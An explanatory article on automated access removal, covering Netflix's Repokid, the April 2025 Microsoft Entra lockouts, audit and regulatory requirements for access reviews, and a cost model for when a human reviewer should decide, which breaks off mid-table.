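When an exception expires, software can end the access without anyone reviewing the case that day. Companies can do the same with ordinary access rights, for instance by removing any right unused for three months or blocking any account whose password appears in a list of stolen ones. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but a mistake in the rule or its data takes access away from people who need it. Netflix built a tool that removed access slowly and kept a copy of what it removed. A single fault at Microsoft in April 2025 locked people out of their accounts at many organisations in one night.

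### How Repokid removed unused permissions

Netflix runs its applications on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Each application has a role that holds its permissions, such as permission to read the files in one folder. These permissions belong to software instead of employees, but they pile up in much the same way. AWS had 9,286 different permissions by 2021, according to Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021) by Travis McPeak, who had led the development of Netflix's tool, Repokid. Developers who couldn't work out which permissions they needed sometimes granted a whole group of related ones.

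In Farrow's *Interview with Travis McPeak* (2018), McPeak explained that security teams don't have time to review every application by hand, so they check the ones that seem important and ignore the rest.

The interview and the documentation for Netflix's *Repokid* describe the alternative:

1. A new application gets a role with a default set of harmless permissions. Anything unusual or dangerous needs a manual review.
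2. AWS records what the application uses.
3. After a set time, Repokid works out a new policy that leaves out the unused permissions. By default it skips roles less than 90 days old.
4. The security team can apply the new policy at once or schedule it, in which case the role becomes eligible seven days later by default.
5. Repokid saves a copy of the old policy and writes the new one over it.
6. If the application breaks, the team restores an earlier version.

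A developer who wanted a permission back needed only a quick conversation with the security team. The team could be generous because Repokid would remove the permission again if the developer didn't use it. Applications that nobody used eventually lost all their permissions. McPeak thought this especially valuable, since nobody installs security fixes on abandoned software.

The team could put a role on a list of exclusions, and developers could opt out. In 2018 Netflix was still working on how to tell developers about coming changes and let them defer or block the changes. The published code lets a company run its own program whenever Repokid schedules a removal, and that program could email the application's owner. Without something like it, the owner gets no notice during the seven days before the removal.

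McPeak told Farrow that this approach eventually produces "perfect least-privilege policies", because every permission that remains is one the application uses. That was too optimistic for the data Repokid had. tl;dr sec's *Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, a set of notes on a talk by McPeak and a colleague, describes two sources. One showed whether an application had used a given AWS service within a certain time. If the application read files from the storage service every day but never deleted any, this source couldn't show that its permission to delete was unused. The other source recorded individual actions, but McPeak, who was by then advising a company that sold a competing product, wrote in 2021 that AWS still didn't log many of them. A permission used only for unlogged actions would therefore look unused.

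Repokid also needed permission to rewrite the policy of any role in each AWS account it managed, so a bad setting could have affected every application in an account. McPeak gave no figures for how many applications Repokid broke.

### A permission used once a year

Suppose an application reads the payroll archive only on the first working day of January, when it sends out tax statements. It ran on Friday 2 January 2026 and is next due on Monday 4 January 2027, 367 days later. A simple rule removes any permission that has gone unused for a set number of days.

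| Waiting period | Application loses the permission on | On 4 January 2027 | An unneeded permission lasts, after its last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 February 2026 | Fails | 30 days |
| 90 days | 2 April 2026 | Fails | 90 days |
| 180 days | 1 July 2026 | Fails | 180 days |
| 365 days | 2 January 2027 | Fails | 365 days |
| 400 days | Never | Works | 400 days |

This application fails on the same morning whether the waiting period is a month or a year, because even 365 days is two days too short. A longer period does help other applications. With a 90-day period, an application that runs monthly keeps its permissions, but one that runs on the first day of each quarter can lose them, because July to September has 92 days. Wrongful removals therefore fall in steps, each time the waiting period passes the length of a common work cycle. However, a longer period also leaves unneeded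 permissions available for longer to anyone who breaks in.

With a 90-day period, nine months pass between the removal and the failure, and whoever is on duty in January may not think of a change made in April. Saved policies help because they show which permissions the role used to have. Restoring only the missing permission is safer than restoring the entire old policy, which could bring back permissions that Netflix had good reason to remove or drop ones it has added since. Netflix warns that careless rollbacks can be destructive.

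Removing access in stages wouldn't catch this mistake. A company might start with ten applications, wait a week and continue if nothing breaks. That works well for faults that appear within a week, but the tax application would pass every stage and then fail in January.

McPeak acknowledged that analysis based on use fails for applications like this one. Netflix identified them, excluded them and reviewed them by hand, which McPeak considered manageable because there were relatively few. Somebody still has to know about the January job and remember to exclude the application. The 90-day minimum age doesn't remove that need, because a role created in February is old enough for Repokid by May, eight months before the application first needs the archive.

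Relying on evidence of use can also preserve access that should be removed. Dana opened the payroll system three weeks ago, so the rule would keep her access even though the colleague she was covering for is back. An intruder's activity counts as use too. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, Amazon's software closes a warning about an unused permission as soon as someone uses that permission. An intruder who tried one out would therefore clear the warning about it. Netflix guarded against this separately by alerting its security team when anyone called an AWS service that the company didn't normally use.

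### What cloud providers offer now

Netflix no longer seems to be developing Repokid. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded the last change to Repokid's code in July 2023, although Netflix hadn't archived the project as of May 2025.

The large cloud providers now have their own tools that examine the same kind of evidence but leave the removal to a person. Google's tool compares the permissions in a role with those used in the past 90 days and suggests a smaller role or none at all. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* states that the tool never applies these suggestions automatically. Someone has to review each one and apply or dismiss it, and Google logs the choice. Amazon's tool drafts a replacement policy, but the customer has to attach it and remove the old one, according to AWS's *Resolve IAM Access Analyzer findings*.

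Both providers let customers change the period to some extent. Google starts making suggestions after 90 days by default, or after 30 or 60, though it warns that a shorter period may make them less accurate. Amazon's standard security service uses a fixed 90-day period, but customers who pay for their own analyser can choose anything from 1 to 365 days, according to Private DevOps' *Least Privilege IAM Without Blocking Your Team*. The tax application would fail even with a 365-day period if someone acted on the suggestion straight away.

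Google also uses a model to predict which unused permissions people will need. If many users who need permissions A and B also need C, Google will suggest keeping C for a user who has recently used only A and B. This should help with ordinary but infrequent tasks. It probably won't help with an unusual annual job, because Google leaves rare patterns of use out of the training data to protect customers' privacy.

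These tools require the customer's approval, but that would protect the tax application only if the person approving knew about the January job. An administrator who doesn't know about it, sees "not used in 90 days" and presses "apply" makes the same mistake that Repokid would have made.

### What happened in April 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, instead of only information about the tokens as it normally does. A refresh token keeps someone signed in to an application without asking for the password again, so anyone who stole one might be able to use the account. Microsoft corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but cancelling them accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

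This account comes from a Microsoft advisory that customers shared online. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes it in full. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the main point in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, saying the company had "inadvertently generated security alerts". Microsoft had no indication that anyone had misused the tokens.

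The advisory dates the alerts to between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the correct date is almost certainly Saturday 19 April. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that Entra blocked an organisation's account that morning. In the organisation's log, an application called "MACE Credential Revocation" appeared at 05:00:42 UTC and cancelled the account's refresh tokens at 05:01.

Many administrators blamed the new application, MACE, which Microsoft uses to send warnings about leaked credentials. BleepingComputer reported that a Microsoft engineer had given one customer the same explanation. Another customer heard that a regional outage was the cause, although Microsoft hadn't reported one. The advisory doesn't mention MACE, but its account fits the log if Microsoft used MACE to cancel the tokens.

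There were good reasons to doubt the alerts. Some of the accounts had passwords that their owners used nowhere else, and did not appear in a public database of leaked credentials. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* notes that even people who signed in without a password got alerts about leaked passwords.

### How existing policies turned alerts into blocks

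A false alert doesn't have to lock anyone out. The lockouts happened in several steps:

1. Microsoft's procedure cancelled the tokens and generated the false alerts.
2. Entra raised the affected users' risk level. One administrator saw it go from zero to high.
3. The organisation already had a policy for high-risk users, which might require a new password or block them altogether.
4. The users had to sign in again because their tokens no longer worked, and Entra applied the policy.

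Several administrators reported error 53003, which means that one of these policies, known as conditional access policies, had blocked the sign-in. Cancelling the tokens probably made the disruption more sudden, because some people might otherwise have kept working in sessions that were already open.

Microsoft supplied the false information, and each customer had already decided how its system would respond. Microsoft lets organisations make that choice according to their tolerance for risk, and acknowledges that some may want to block high-risk users. It recommends first trying a policy in "report-only" mode, which shows what the policy would have done without affecting anyone. That is good advice, but a trial in March would have shown only the usual alerts, because Microsoft had not yet caused the fault.

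A policy that only requires a new password can also lock users out. Some companies have people change their passwords on the company's own servers instead of in Entra. According to Redmondmag (2023), Entra couldn't detect those changes, so users who had changed their passwords as required stayed locked out. Microsoft had added a setting to fix this by 2023, but each company has to turn it on.

### Restoring access

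Administrators could let people back in mainly by resetting the password, which clears the risk in Entra, or by selecting "Confirm user safe". The affected account at Office 365 for IT Pros needed only a self-service password reset, which its owner could do without help.

"Confirm user safe" is quick, but according to Microsoft, it removes both the user's risk and the detections behind it. An administrator who marked everybody safe that morning could have dismissed warnings of a real break-in along with the false alarms. Petri therefore recommended checking when Entra had last updated each user's risk and clearing only the accounts affected by this incident.

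Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people lost access. Microsoft wrote that it had logged the tokens of "a small percentage of users", which could still be a very large number. The other figures come from administrators posting on Reddit. One, at a company that manages computer systems for other businesses, said about a third of its accounts were locked. A security monitoring firm reported more than 20,000 notifications about its customers, but this is not a count of blocked accounts, because a customer without a blocking policy might have had alerts but no lockouts. Some organisations had only a few affected users, and Office 365 for IT Pros had one.

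Microsoft promised affected customers a full review of the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*, but doesn't appear to have published it.

Microsoft has since made it easier for people to unblock themselves. Its current documentation, as recorded by Entra Diff, describes a Microsoft-managed policy that lets flagged users clear the risk themselves, whether they normally sign in with a password or without one. A false alert would then delay most people by a few minutes. Microsoft has also kept adding automatic responses. Entra Diff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026) describes one from August 2026 that disables a device if Microsoft believes an attacker added it to someone's account.

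### Why one fault can reach so many accounts

Repokid and the lockouts both took access away without a human decision on each case, but almost everything else about them differed.

| | Repokid | April 2025 lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before access stops | Role must be 90 days old by default, with an optional 7 days after scheduling | Until the user's next sign-in |
| Reach of one run or fault | One role, a chosen set or a whole AWS account | Users in many organisations |
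| Shared cause of error | Gaps in the data on use, or too short a waiting period | One procedure at Microsoft |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the saved policy | Reset the password or mark the user safe |
| Who can stop it | The security team, or a developer who opts out | Microsoft can stop the alerts, and each customer can change its own policy |

Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one within the same hour, as software easily can. Suppose one system wrongly blocks one account a month, and another blocks nobody for 99 months and then 100 people in a single morning. Each makes 100 mistakes over 100 months, so a report of average error rates would show no difference between them. The first system adds one help desk call a month. After the second system's failure, if two people work through the queue at ten minutes per account, the last employee waits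 more than eight hours.

A company can reduce mistaken lockouts by limiting how much access software removes before a person reviews the removals. If Entra normally flags two users a day, twenty in an hour is a reason to pause the blocks and investigate. However, a real attack on many accounts would also produce a surge of alerts, and pausing would give the attackers more time. Asking flagged users for fresh proof of identity would be a reasonable compromise, since an employee can usually provide it and a thief with only a password can't.

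It also matters who can stop the automation. Netflix ran Repokid on its own systems, so a person whose application broke could talk to the people who ran the tool. In April 2025, customers couldn't stop Microsoft's alerts. They could only change how their own policies responded, which required an administrator who could still sign in. Companies that block accounts automatically should therefore keep an emergency administrator account that the blocking policy doesn't cover, and monitor it closely.

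### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

Still, a person should not decide every case, because stolen passwords come in far too quickly. Microsoft (2016) described millions of attacks every day in which the criminal had the right username and password. Reviewing even one million a day, at a minute each, would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. While a case waited for review, the thief could copy the data, which is harder to undo than a password reset.

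Staff who leave are a different problem because the company usually knows they have left. An employee who resigns the day after a quarterly review could keep her access for three months if the company waited for the next review to remove it. The personnel record is better evidence than inactivity because it shows directly that she no longer needs access. It can also be wrong, but a mistaken leaving date would normally affect only one person. According to tl;dr sec, Netflix's engineers hoped to go further and automatically remove people from AWS accounts they no longer used, which would also cover developers who had changed teams.

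The attack on Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, shows how expensive a forgotten account can be. Bloomberg reported in June 2021 that the attackers had entered the company's network through a remote-access account that was no longer in use but still worked. The account's password later turned up in a batch of leaked passwords, and the account didn't require a second proof of identity. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

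A rule that disabled idle accounts would have closed this one if it had been idle long enough. An alert about the leaked password might also have stopped the attackers if the leak had been discovered before they used it. Nobody at Colonial was using the account, so removing it would hardly have inconvenienced anyone.

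## What laws and auditors require of the reviewer

Several laws and standards require companies to look for unneeded access, such as the forgotten account at Colonial Pipeline. They differ in how much of the work a person must do. The payment card standard requires a manager to accept the result of each review. US law on financial reporting requires evidence that a company's controls work but doesn't mention access reviews. None of the rules below expressly requires a human to decide on each access right.

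### Who has to review what, and how often

PCI DSS is a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle payment card data. Under Requirement 7.2.4, which Microsoft quotes in its compliance guide, these businesses must review all user accounts and their access at least once every six months. They must check that access fits each person's job and address any that doesn't. Management must also acknowledge that "access remains appropriate." The requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025, according to myctrl.tools.

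Only a person can give that acknowledgement, but the requirement doesn't specify how closely that person must look at each access right. Read literally, it would allow an AI agent to examine 10,000 access rights and a manager to sign one statement about the result.

PCI DSS also lets companies meet many of its requirements by their own methods, as long as they achieve a stated objective. For requirement 7.2.4, the objective, as reprinted by SECURITM, is that management periodically verifies that access is correct. Verifying is harder to hand to an agent than acknowledging, so a company that uses its own method may need more human work.

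A business can't use its own methods for this review if a card company or its bank has singled it out for extra checks, for example after a data breach. According to WithPCI, a website that reprints the standard, the assessor has to interview the people responsible and examine supporting documents, so a manager who pressed "approve all" might have trouble answering the assessor's questions.

WithPCI also reprints a separate rule for accounts that belong to software. The company uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to review them, and management again acknowledges the result. An AI agent that helps with access reviews usually has such an account, so someone has to review the agent's access too.

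NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies and many companies follow, includes two different reviews. Under control AC-2, as reprinted by Open Security Architecture, the reviewer checks whether each account complies with the organisation's account management rules. Under AC-6(7), the reviewer checks whether the holder still needs the privileges. Dana, who moved from payroll to human resources, would pass the first review because she is a current employee with a properly approved account. She would fail the second once the colleague she was covering for had returned.

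Both controls let the organisation choose how often to review. But under NIST's commentary on AC-6(7), in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation that can't reconfirm the need for a privilege takes corrective action. A setting that keeps access whenever the reviewer doesn't respond or selects "don't know" conflicts with this guidance unless somebody follows up.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its technical standards, reprinted by Springlex (2024), require these companies to assign roles for granting, reviewing and revoking access. Companies must update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. They must also withdraw access "without undue delay" when somebody leaves or no longer needs it, so a bank that knew in January that Dana no longer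 needed payroll access couldn't wait until the June campaign to remove it.

| Rule | How often | Human step | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 7.2.4, user accounts | Every six months | Management acknowledges the result | Company deals with inappropriate access |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1, software accounts | Set by the company's risk analysis | Management acknowledges the result | Company deals with inappropriate access |
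| NIST AC-2 and AC-6(7) | Set by the organisation | None specified for each decision | Accounts follow the rules, and unneeded privileges go |
| DORA technical standards | Yearly, or six-monthly for critical functions | Company assigns the roles | Unneeded access goes without undue delay |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No interval for access reviews | Senior officers answer for the controls | Controls over financial reporting work |

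### Why Sarbanes-Oxley leads to access reviews

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. For most larger companies, the external auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify that they are responsible for the controls.

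Access matters because someone who can both create a supplier and pay it could set up a fake supplier and send it money. A company might prevent this through strict approval of new access, software that blocks the combination, a quarterly access review, or some mixture. If the company relies on the quarterly review, the auditor may test it as a control. The company can choose which controls to rely on, but once it has told the auditor that managers examine every line of the review, the control has failed to operate as designed in any campaign where they don't.

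The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors. Its standard AS 2201 requires them to determine whether a control would work if people followed it, whether people did follow it, and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

### How a finished campaign can fail an audit

In this invented example, a company reviews access to its accounting system, and the campaign's dashboard shows all 1,000 lines decided. Reviewers approved 980 and revoked 20. An auditor might find the following.

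| What the dashboard shows | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of 1,000 lines decided | The accounting system contained 1,060 access rights, and the import had missed 60 |
| Every line had a reviewer | One reviewer decided on 150 lines without knowing what the access codes meant |
| 980 approvals | One manager approved 300 of them in two minutes and can't explain any |
| 20 revocations | Five of the 20 employees still have the access six weeks later |

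The campaign was complete only for the list it used. The missing 60 don't appear in the campaign's own records, so to find them the auditor has to compare its list with a fresh one from the accounting system. Accounts that administrators create directly in an application are particularly likely to be missing from the central access software, and they may be among the most powerful. The data beside each line also need checking, because even a careful reviewer who sees the wrong job title can judge the access against the wrong job.

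A reviewer's competence depends partly on which access entries they are assigned. The administrator at the telecommunications company who approved access for two former employees had the authority to decide but didn't know they had left. A company can fix this by assigning such entries to the employee's manager or by showing the employee's leaving date on the review screen.

The 300 quick approvals are the hardest to judge because they may all be right. AS 2201 ranks the auditor's methods from least to most evidence usually provided, starting with asking people, then watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone isn't enough. The PCAOB's staff warned in a 2013 practice alert that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Better evidence would be the manager's questions to the payroll team, a note of which lines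 she investigated and why, or a record of the errors she found and what happened to them.

An auditor can also take a random sample of approvals and decide each one again using personnel records and job descriptions. If 5 per cent of a manager's approvals are wrong, an auditor who checks 25 has a 28 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.95 to the power of 25). If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is 78 per cent. A sample of 25 would usually expose a manager who got a fifth of the approvals wrong, but finding no errors in it is weak evidence that the approvals are right.

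An auditor can easily find the five revocations that never happened by looking in the accounting system. They may also be the most embarrassing, since the company knew these people shouldn't have the access. An auditor would want to know whether any of these people used it in those six weeks, as somebody in Texas did with a former employee's credentials.

None of this automatically means the company fails its audit. A fault in a control is a deficiency. It becomes a material weakness, which management has to disclose, if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a material misstatement in the accounts. If Dana could change salaries but somebody in finance compares every change with a signed request, her access may be a minor deficiency. It may be a serious one if nobody makes that comparison and 40 people have the same access.

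PCI DSS differs because 7.2.4 is itself a requirement. A company that left inappropriate access in place would violate it even if another control prevented any loss.

### When an AI agent is part of the control

Under AS 2201, an auditor who has thoroughly tested a fully automated control can rely on that test in later years, after confirming that the program hasn't changed and that the company properly controls changes to it. This approach suits a rule that disables accounts after 90 days without a sign-in well, since the rule does the same thing every time.

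An AI agent is hard to audit because its supplier may update the language model, somebody may edit its instructions, and the same facts may not always produce the same recommendation. The auditor would need to know which version made which recommendations and would probably have to test a sample from each. Microsoft's withdrawn agent would have been easier to audit than most, because it used a fixed formula to produce its recommendations.

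Adding a manager who approves the agent's recommendations doesn't simplify the audit, because the auditor still has to test whichever of the two the company relies on as the control. If that is the manager, the auditor has to test whether she can catch the agent's errors and whether she does. If it is the agent, the manager's approval adds little. A company that can't decide which one is the control may have no evidence that either one works.

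The PCAOB has given little specific direction on AI. CalCPA, California's accountancy association, notes that the board's amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically cover AI, so audit firms assume that older standards permit it with proper validation. In November 2025, two of the board's members called for a "human-in-the-lead" model and warned that AI could erode auditors' scepticism, as King & Spalding report. They were discussing audits and financial reporting, not access reviews, but an auditor who asks an AI tool whether managers examined their lists could approve, without checking, reviews that the managers also approved without checking. By May 2026, the board had received dozens of comment letters urging it to do more about risks such as AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

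### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of possible automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

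Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the flight simulator experiment, teaching students about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of problems they missed. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law concentrates on providers and does too little about other causes of the bias, such as working conditions. A provider can display a warning, but it can't stop a customer from giving one manager 500 lines to review on a short deadline.

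### Is access certification high-risk?

The EU AI Act probably doesn't usually require human oversight of automatic access removal, though this depends on what else the company does with the system. Much automatic removal falls outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For example, Article 14 doesn't require human oversight of an inactivity rule, even if the rule locks out a whole department.

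The most relevant high-risk category for AI agents is employment, which covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotes or dismisses workers, allocates tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains these terms.

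Ordinary operational decisions, such as who sits where, don't count as changing the terms of someone's work. Removing Dana's payroll access seems to be one of these decisions, since her pay, hours and duties stay the same. AI that a company uses "purely and exclusively" to protect its property and assets also doesn't count as monitoring behaviour for employment purposes, an exemption that would cover many access reviews.

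But the draft also counts "employee risk profiling" as an evaluation of behaviour when it concerns whether people follow, or might break, workplace rules. An agent that looks for unusual sign-ins could fit both descriptions. Whether it is exempt then depends largely on the words "purely and exclusively". The exemption should apply if the security team alone uses the agent's risk scores to protect its systems, but not if a manager also sees the scores before deciding on Dana's promotion.

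The table applies the draft's reasoning to several uses of an AI agent. The freelancer's case closely follows one of the draft's examples, in which a tutoring platform's AI permanently closes tutors' accounts after persistently low ratings.

| What the agent does | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends removing Dana's payroll access because she changed jobs | Not high-risk, if the company uses it only to protect its systems |
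| Gives employees risk scores that managers also use in appraisals | High-risk |
| Closes a freelancer's only work account after poor ratings | High-risk, because this in effect ends the working relationship |
| Reviews who can log in to a power station's control system | Not high-risk if it serves only cybersecurity |

The last row comes under a different category, critical infrastructure, where AI is high-risk if it is a safety component. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components by whether they directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm. An agent that reviews logins protects it only indirectly. The distinction is reasonable in most offices but less so at a power station, where wrongly removing an engineer's access could lock them out during an emergency.

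Keeping a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft treats a decision as the AI's if a person formally makes it but relies significantly on the AI's output. A system also stays in the high-risk category if its work is divided among several agents that together serve a high-risk purpose.

Some systems in a listed category can be exempt from the duties, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A tool that gathers Dana's job title, leaving date and last sign-in might qualify. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to assess things like their reliability or behaviour.

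The guidelines aren't binding. Consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The duties also do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the categories discussed above, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

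### When a human step is more than formal

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Closing the account through which a freelancer gets all her work could have such an effect, though losing access to one database for a morning is unlikely to.

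The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what "solely" means in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

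If an access decision has serious effects and the manager nearly always follows the agent, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by logging the manager's name. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the manager must also have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who sees only the agent's recommendation can't consider all that data, even with the authority to overrule the agent.

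If a company's managers nearly always agree with the agent, their agreement doesn't show whether they really decide, because careful reviewers also follow good advice. The company would need other evidence, such as records of what each manager examined and of cases in which she reversed the agent's mistakes.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green thinks laws rely far too readily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and raised two objections. First, people generally can't do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, requiring this oversight anyway makes governments feel safe adopting faulty algorithms and lets the agencies and vendors responsible blame the human overseer.

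A company can easily repeat this mistake in access reviews by using human review to justify an agent that makes many errors. Suppose it is considering an agent that wrongly approves a lot of old access. Its security chief has doubts, but the purchase goes ahead because managers will make the final decisions. The managers then accept nearly everything the agent recommends and catch few of its errors. When an intruder later uses one of those accounts, the log lists the account holder's manager as the approver.

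Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Companies don't answer to voters in this way, but the first step is easy to apply to them. A company could test its managers on lists with planted errors before claiming that they will catch the agent's mistakes.

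Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can be involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as to explain a decision, treat those affected with respect, slow a process down or take responsibility for it. They share many of Green's worries and want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs a human should do. If Dana is locked out while she is still covering for her colleague, she needs somebody who can listen to her and restore the access, even if that person would have reviewed the 84 lines no better than the agent.

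That is also the best argument for naming an accountable person. Without one, the manager can blame the agent, the security team can blame the manager, and the vendor can point to the settings the customer chose. A person who expects to answer for the results has a reason to ask for error rates before the campaign begins.

The danger is naming the wrong person as responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which she had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Dana's manager is an obvious candidate because she didn't choose the agent, can't see how it weighs the evidence and has only two days to finish her list.

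Sarbanes-Oxley and DORA are better models because they place responsibility higher up. Sarbanes-Oxley requires senior officers to certify that they are responsible for the controls, and DORA gives a financial company's management body ultimate responsibility for its technology risk. These people can give reviewers more time, pay for tests or stop using the agent. Dana's manager can still answer for what she knew about Dana, such as whether the cover work had ended.

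## Working out which decisions to automate

PCI DSS, Sarbanes-Oxley and the AI Act largely let companies choose which access decisions to automate. A company can work out much of this from the cost of a reviewer's time and the costs of the two possible mistakes, which are keeping access that should be removed and removing access that should be kept. The calculation is simple, but some of the figures are hard to get.

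### The tipping point between keeping and removing

Let p be the probability that an access right is excessive. K is the cost of keeping the right if it is excessive, and R is the cost of removing it if its holder needs it, including the help desk call and the lost work. K is an average over many rights, most of which never cause harm. For example, if an old payroll right has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a €300,000 loss before the next campaign, K is €300.

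Keeping the right costs p × K on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × R. Removal is cheaper when p × K > (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

p > R / (K + R)

If keeping an excessive right costs €300 (K) and wrongly removing a right costs €100 (R), the tipping point is 25 per cent. Software should then remove a right that is 30 per cent likely to be excessive. Such removals will be wrong seven times out of ten, but each mistake costs a third as much as keeping an excessive right. Machine learning researchers call this cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) analyses it.

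The tipping point differs between access rights. If R is €100, the tipping point is 5 per cent for a payroll right with a K of €1,900 and 91 per cent for a drawing program with a K of €10. A rule that removes any right "more likely than not" to be excessive would therefore keep too many payroll rights and remove too many drawing programs. A company that can restore access quickly, as Netflix could from its saved policies, has a lower R and can remove more rights.

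### When to ask a person

Suppose a reviewer's time costs c per line. She misses a share m of excessive rights and wrongly removes a share w of needed ones. Sending her a line costs, on average:

c + p × m × K + (1 − p) × w × R

Escalation is worthwhile when this is less than the cost of the cheaper automatic choice. Comparing it with each automatic choice in turn gives two limits:

- lower limit = (c + wR) / ((1 − m)K + wR)
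- upper limit = ((1 − w)R − c) / (mK + (1 − w)R)

Software should keep rights whose probability of being excessive (p) is below the lower limit, remove those above the upper limit, and send the rest to the reviewer. If her time costs €4 per right, she misses 30 per cent of excessive rights, and she wrongly removes 5 per cent of needed ones, she should review the rights with a p between about 4 and 49 per cent.

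A reviewer helps most at the tipping point, where both automatic choices cost the same. If she isn't worth her time there, she isn't worth it anywhere. So the range exists only if:

c < (1 − m − w) × K × R / (K + R)

A reviewer who approves everything has an m of 1 and a w of 0, so the right-hand side is zero. Even if her time were free, she could at best match the better automatic choice. The same is true of someone who removes everything or decides by tossing a coin. Automatic approval would also make the log more accurate, because it would show that nobody had looked.

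### A campaign of 10,000 access rights

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent sorts 10,000 access rights into three groups, and its probabilities are correct.

| Group | Access rights | Chance of being excessive | Excessive | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably needed | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 7,920 |
| Uncertain | 1,500 | 20% | 300 | 1,200 |
| Almost certainly excessive | 500 | 96% | 480 | 20 |

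The costs and the reviewers' error rates are the same as above: K is €300, R is €100, c is €4, m is 30 per cent and w is 5 per cent. The agent would remove only the last group, because only its probability is above the 25 per cent tipping point.

In one arrangement, reviewers see the agent's recommendation on every line. This example assumes that the recommendations halve review time, and that reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones and overturn 2.5 per cent of the right ones.

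| Arrangement | Lines people review | Excessive rights kept | Needed rights removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything without AI | 10,000 | 258 | 457 | €163,100 |
| People review everything with AI recommendations | 10,000 | 278 | 242 | €127,600 |
| Agent decides everything | 0 | 380 | 20 | €116,000 |
| Agent decides both ends, people decide the uncertain group | 1,500 | 170 | 80 | €65,000 |

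Full human review costs the most, partly because reviewers wrongly remove 396 rights from the "probably needed" group, which contained few rights that should be removed. Giving reviewers the agent's recommendations lowers the cost, but it remains slightly higher than when the agent decides alone. If reviewers corrected 70 per cent of the agent's mistakes, the total would fall to €81,200, still more than the split arrangement costs.

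The split arrangement leaves 80 excessive rights in the group that nobody reviews. Reviewing that group would cost €32,000 in reviewers' time and prevent at most €24,000 of losses. The €24,000 figure holds only if K is about €300 for each of the 80 rights. A right that lets someone administer the whole network belongs in a separate calculation, with a much larger K.

The best arrangement depends on the reviewers' miss rate:

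| Miss rate | People review everything without AI | Agent decides everything | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
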